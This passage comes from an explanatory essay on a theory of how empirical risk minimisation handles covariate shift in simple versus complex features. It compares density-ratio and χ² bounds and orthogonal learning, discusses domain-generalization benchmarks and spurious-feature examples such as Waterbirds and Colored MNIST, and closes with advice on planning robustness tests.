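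The density ratios are also unbounded, because when a normal distribution widens, the ratio of the new density to the old keeps growing with distance from the mean. In an appendix, Simchowitz and colleagues extend the split bound to such cases by capping the ratio and adding a penalty for the share of test data whose ratio exceeds the cap. They don't calculate this bound for the robot arm.

### Comparing unlike shifts

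Outside the synthetic problem, nothing ensures that the two shifts in a comparison are equally large. A standard deviation of 15 is 25% of the average mass, and one of 0.1 is 20% of the average damping, but these percentages don't show which feature moves further in a way that matters for the task. Shifts that look equal in percentage terms can also differ in size. If 2% of training faces were bald and 25% had big lips, raising each share to 50% would give largest density ratios of 25 for baldness and 2 for lips. The simple feature would then have shifted more, and resilience to that shift would be more impressive than it looks in the graph. With other proportions, the bias could go the other way.

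None of the five experiments changes the correlation between the features while keeping each feature's distribution fixed. The theorem's guarantee is strongest in this case, because ν_y stays at 1 however large ν_xy becomes. The Waterbirds images could be used to test this case by keeping half of the birds waterbirds and half of the backgrounds water, and changing only which birds appear on which backgrounds.

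Simchowitz and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across domains when they introduce the results, but in the discussion they write that their measure of simplicity was predictive "in most of our experiments". Every experiment in the paper follows the pattern, and they don't identify any exceptions.

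## What the result says about robustness

The theorem assumes covariate shift, so it covers cases where the correlation between x and y weakens or reverses, but not cases where the relationship between the inputs and the target changes. Its basic form is also uninformative when ν_xy is infinite. Simchowitz and colleagues loosen this restriction by measuring the shift in other ways.

### Finer measures of shift

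A density ratio takes account of every event, even one that makes no difference to the error of any function in the class. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore define ν_1 as the largest factor by which the shift can multiply the part of f's error that g can't absorb:

ν_1 = the largest value, over all f in F, of E_test[(f − f⋆ − β_f)²] / E_train[(f − f⋆ − β_f)²].

They define ν_2 in the same way for g − g⋆ + β_f, the remaining error in g. (Their formula has a minus sign before β_f, apparently a misprint.) Theorems 1 and 3 still hold when ν_1 and ν_2 replace ν_xy and ν_y, and the replacements are never larger.

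They can be much smaller. Suppose the walking robot's power draw is linear in its load. In training, the load is 0 or 2 kg with equal probability on every kind of terrain. At test, it is spread evenly between 0 and 4 kg. Almost every test load is one that never occurs in training, so ν_xy is infinite. But if the learned coefficient is wrong by e, the error that g can't absorb is e × (load − 1), because the average training load is 1 kg. The mean square of (load − 1) is 1 in training and 7/3 at test, so ν_1 is 7/3 whatever the value of e.

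Lemma 3.4 generalises this calculation to any linear class F. It compares how widely x spreads, in training and at test, around its training average for each y. However, the finite answer comes from the assumption of linearity. If the motors become less efficient above 3 kg, training data with only two loads can't reveal it.

The refinement helps much less when a correlation reverses. In the two-bit example, the part of f's error that g can't absorb is nine times as large when the bits disagree as when they agree. Its mean square is about 8.1 times as large in test as in training, so ν_1 is only slightly below ν_xy, which is 9.

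Lemma 3.5 replaces the largest density ratio with the χ² divergence, which is the average ratio over the test data, minus 1. For small enough training errors, and up to a constant factor,

test risk ≲ B√(R[f] × χ²_xy) + B√(training risk × χ²_y).

The χ² bound is useful when the density ratio has no upper limit but is rarely large. If the standard deviation of the cube's mass in the robot arm task rises from 15 to 20, the ratio is unbounded but the χ² divergence is only about 0.59. The divergence becomes infinite at a standard deviation of about 21. The drawback is that the bound depends on the square root of R[f], so reducing R[f] to a hundredth of its value reduces its term in the bound only to a tenth.

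### Other theories of covariate shift

To measure how much of the test data falls where training data are sparse, Zamolodtchikov averages p^(−γ) over the test inputs, where p is the training density. This average may be infinite for large γ. Let γ* be the value beyond which it is infinite. The error shrinks roughly as n^(−γ*) or at the usual rate without shift, whichever is slower.

For example, suppose the target is a Lipschitz function of one input, for which the usual rate is n^(−2/3), and the training inputs have an exponential distribution with mean 1. If the test distribution is exponential with mean 1.2, the density ratio is unbounded, but the rate doesn't change. If the test mean is 5, γ* is 0.2. With a million examples, n^(−2/3) is 0.0001 and n^(−0.2) is 0.063.

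Zamolodtchikov proves that a nearest-neighbour method attains these rates up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case over comparable shifts. Simchowitz and colleagues have no such lower bound. However, Zamolodtchikov's theory treats all inputs alike, so it can't be used to judge whether a shift in a simple input is safer. Zamolodtchikov also cites earlier work in which unpenalised least squares, a form of ERM, adapts to shift about as well as a method that adjusts its smoothing at every point. This independently supports the idea that ERM performs better under shift than the standard bound suggests.

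If we know the test inputs in advance, we can give more weight to the training examples that resemble them. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when the ratio of the test density to the training density is unknown and unbounded. The method first estimates the ratio of the test density to a mixture of the two densities, because this ratio can't be arbitrarily large. It then caps the estimate and converts it into an estimate of the original ratio. With enough unlabelled inputs from both distributions, kernel methods that use these weights learn at nearly the best possible rate.

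### Orthogonal learning

Orthogonal learning also needs extra information, but about g⋆ rather than the test inputs. The version by Dylan Foster and Vasilis Syrgkanis (2019), as Simchowitz and colleagues describe it, first estimates g⋆ from separate data and then fits f so that small errors in that estimate have little effect on it. For the walking robot, the separate data could come from runs without a payload, because the power draw would then depend only on the terrain.

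If we leave out noise, constants and logarithms, the two bounds on the test risk are:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| ERM | ν_xy (rate(F) + rate⋆(G)²) + ν_y rate(G) |
| Orthogonal learning | ν_x (rate(F) + rate(G)²) + ν_y rate(G) |

For the Lipschitz class used earlier, the two squared rates are the same.

Orthogonal learning has ν_x, the largest ratio for x alone, where ERM has ν_xy. It estimates f⋆ itself, so the error in f depends only on x. In the two-bit example ν_x is 1 and ν_xy is 9. Its squared term is also smaller when G is a small class. With the finite classes considered earlier (d₁ = 10, d₂ = 10,000, a million examples and a ratio of 100), Theorem 1 gives a bound of about 1.0 for ERM and Theorem 3 gives 0.29. The bound for orthogonal learning is

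100 × (0.00001 + 0.0001) + 0.01 ≈ 0.02,

even if ν_x is also 100.

ERM has the advantage of needing no separate data and no change to the training procedure. Simchowitz and colleagues argue that the extra information is rarely available, whereas conditional completeness holds in standard settings for orthogonal learning, such as partially linear regression. They attribute the factor ν_xy to ERM's inability to separate f⋆ from what g can absorb, but leave open what causes the larger squared term.

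### Why plain ERM is hard to beat

Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that ERM has a strong record because it limits the damage from shifts in simple features without requiring anyone to specify which features are simple or which will shift. This is a conjecture, since a bound on ERM can't show that other methods do worse, and orthogonal learning can have a better bound.

There is fairly strong evidence that ERM is hard to beat. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine popular algorithms under identical conditions and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the state of the art. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reported that no alternative training objective was significantly better than ERM overall.

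Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, including ERM, on data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That is fair for sentiment analysis, where the best method reached 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but less fair for the other two tasks. The best method beat ERM by 4 to 6 points at recognising actions in kitchen videos, and at diagnosing motor faults the best method reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. No method was best everywhere, and the one that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults.

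Such mixed results may arise partly because protection against shift involves a trade-off. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares upper bounds for ERM and two robust methods, and finds that the bounds for the robust methods have a smaller term for sensitivity to shift but an added penalty.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, offer a different explanation, which is that ERM does well when the training data come from sufficiently different environments. They tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes. Each digit's colour is correlated with its label, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. They varied how often the colour disagrees with the label:

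| Network | Accuracy with 10% disagreement | Accuracy with 90% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, trained at 10% and 20% | 83.6% | 28.3% |
| ERM, trained at 10% and 50% | 76.3% | 49.5% |
| ERM, trained without colour | 64.6% | 64.5% |

More varied training data made ERM rely less on colour, as they predicted. The results also show that an average score can mislead. ERM trained at 10% and 20% averaged 63.7% over three test environments, within a point of the best specialised method, but it did far worse than the colourless network when the correlation reversed.

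Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this test, because the shift isn't a covariate shift. The colour depends on the recorded label, even when that label is wrong, so it helps to reveal which labels are wrong. For example, an image's shape might suggest class 1 while its colour suggests class 0. If colour and label disagree in 15% of training images, the label of such an image is 1 with probability 0.35 in training. If they disagree in 90% of test images, that probability is 0.96 at test. The same image has a different expected target, so the best predictor for the training data is wrong at test, and more data from the training distribution wouldn't help.

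*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction theoretically, by comparing ERM with invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for relationships that hold in every training environment. Under covariate shift, the two methods reach the same solution in the limit of infinite data, and neither is clearly better on finite samples. When some inputs are effects of the target, as colour is here, or when a hidden factor influences both, ERM remains biased however much data it has.

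Discarding unstable features can also hurt performance. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that when some causes of the target are unobserved, other features can act as proxies for them. If the association between the proxies and those causes survives the shift, invariant methods often do worse than ERM. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates shifts that introduce new kinds of data from shifts that change correlations, and suggests that this difference may help explain why specialised methods look no better than ERM.

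### Simple features as shortcuts

Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions, seems to contradict the paper's main finding. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), this bias can lead networks to rely on features that are easy to extract but unreliable, and so to generalise poorly under shift. On this view, we should worry most about shifts in simple features.

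Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a standard example of the problem. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) notes that ERM relies on the background even though the bird alone determines the label. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which for Waterbirds is the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined data pooled from several sources, where a network can use signs of an example's source to predict its label. When the association between source and label changed, ERM's worst-group accuracy was poor even if one used the test data to choose when to stop training.

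The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a network recognises 98% of birds on their usual background and 60% on the other. If half of the test birds are waterbirds and backgrounds are chosen at random, independently of the type of bird, half of the birds will be on their usual background whether land makes up 10% or 90% of the pictures. Accuracy will be 79% in either case, so by the paper's kind of test the network is perfectly resilient to shifts in the background. But if waterbirds and land backgrounds each stay at 50% and the share of birds on their usual background drops from 95% to 5%, accuracy falls from 96% to 62%.

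The theorem is supposed to cover reversed correlations too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Let x be the background and y the bird. The background adds nothing once we know the bird, so f⋆ is zero, and any use of the background is an error in f. In the two-bit example, a model that predicts x when the target is y has R[f] = 0.09 out of a training risk of 0.1. By Theorem 2, R[f] becomes small as the data grow, so ERM should eventually stop using the shortcut. Simchowitz and colleagues don't test the following reasons why real networks may keep using it, which are inferences from the theorem's assumptions.

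If every waterbird in the training data appears on water and every landbird on land, the background predicts the label perfectly, and ν_xy is infinite for a test set that breaks the pattern. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls training examples that break such a pattern bias-conflicting, and notes that a learner can use them to avoid spurious features. Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions, has a similar problem with actions missing from the record. Researchers there call density ratios like ν_xy concentrability coefficients. Krishnamurthy's later work on language models uses a related idea, coverage, which measures how much probability a model already gives to good answers.

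The exceptions may also be too few. If they make up 1% of the training data, a model that uses only the background has an excess risk of just 0.01 in training, but its risk is close to 1 if all or nearly all test pairings are exceptions. The theorem rules out such a model only once there is enough data to reduce R[f] well below 0.01, and recognising birds is the hard part of the task.

Finally, the theorem assumes exact minimisation over classes that are not too large for the amount of data. A large network can often fit every training example in many ways. It might classify most birds by their background and memorise the exceptions. The solution it reaches depends on the training process and the architecture. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that simplicity bias often stops standard training from learning further features. *Do We Always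 Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which the simplicity bias of a common type of network is a disadvantage, and improves generalisation by changing the functions its units compute.

These problems are less likely when both inputs actually affect the target. A model of the robot's power draw needs the terrain to predict well, unless load and terrain are closely correlated in training. But a model of bird types can predict well while hardly using the bird itself, if the background is a good enough substitute. The paper's finding is therefore more plausible for a simple feature that affects the target than for one that is only correlated with it.

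### Using the result to plan tests

The result is most useful to someone deploying a model for deciding what to test first. They can measure each feature's generalization gap on the training distribution and begin with shifts in the features with the largest gaps. This ranking may be wrong because it rests on upper bounds and a handful of experiments, so it doesn't guarantee that a model is safe against shifts in the simple features.

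A simple feature that is strongly correlated with the target in training needs a separate test, with the correlation reversed and accuracy reported for each combination of features. Counting how often each combination occurs in the training data is also useful. If the robot has carried only light loads on steep ground, its owners can't use the theorem to predict how it will handle a heavy load there and will have to test it.
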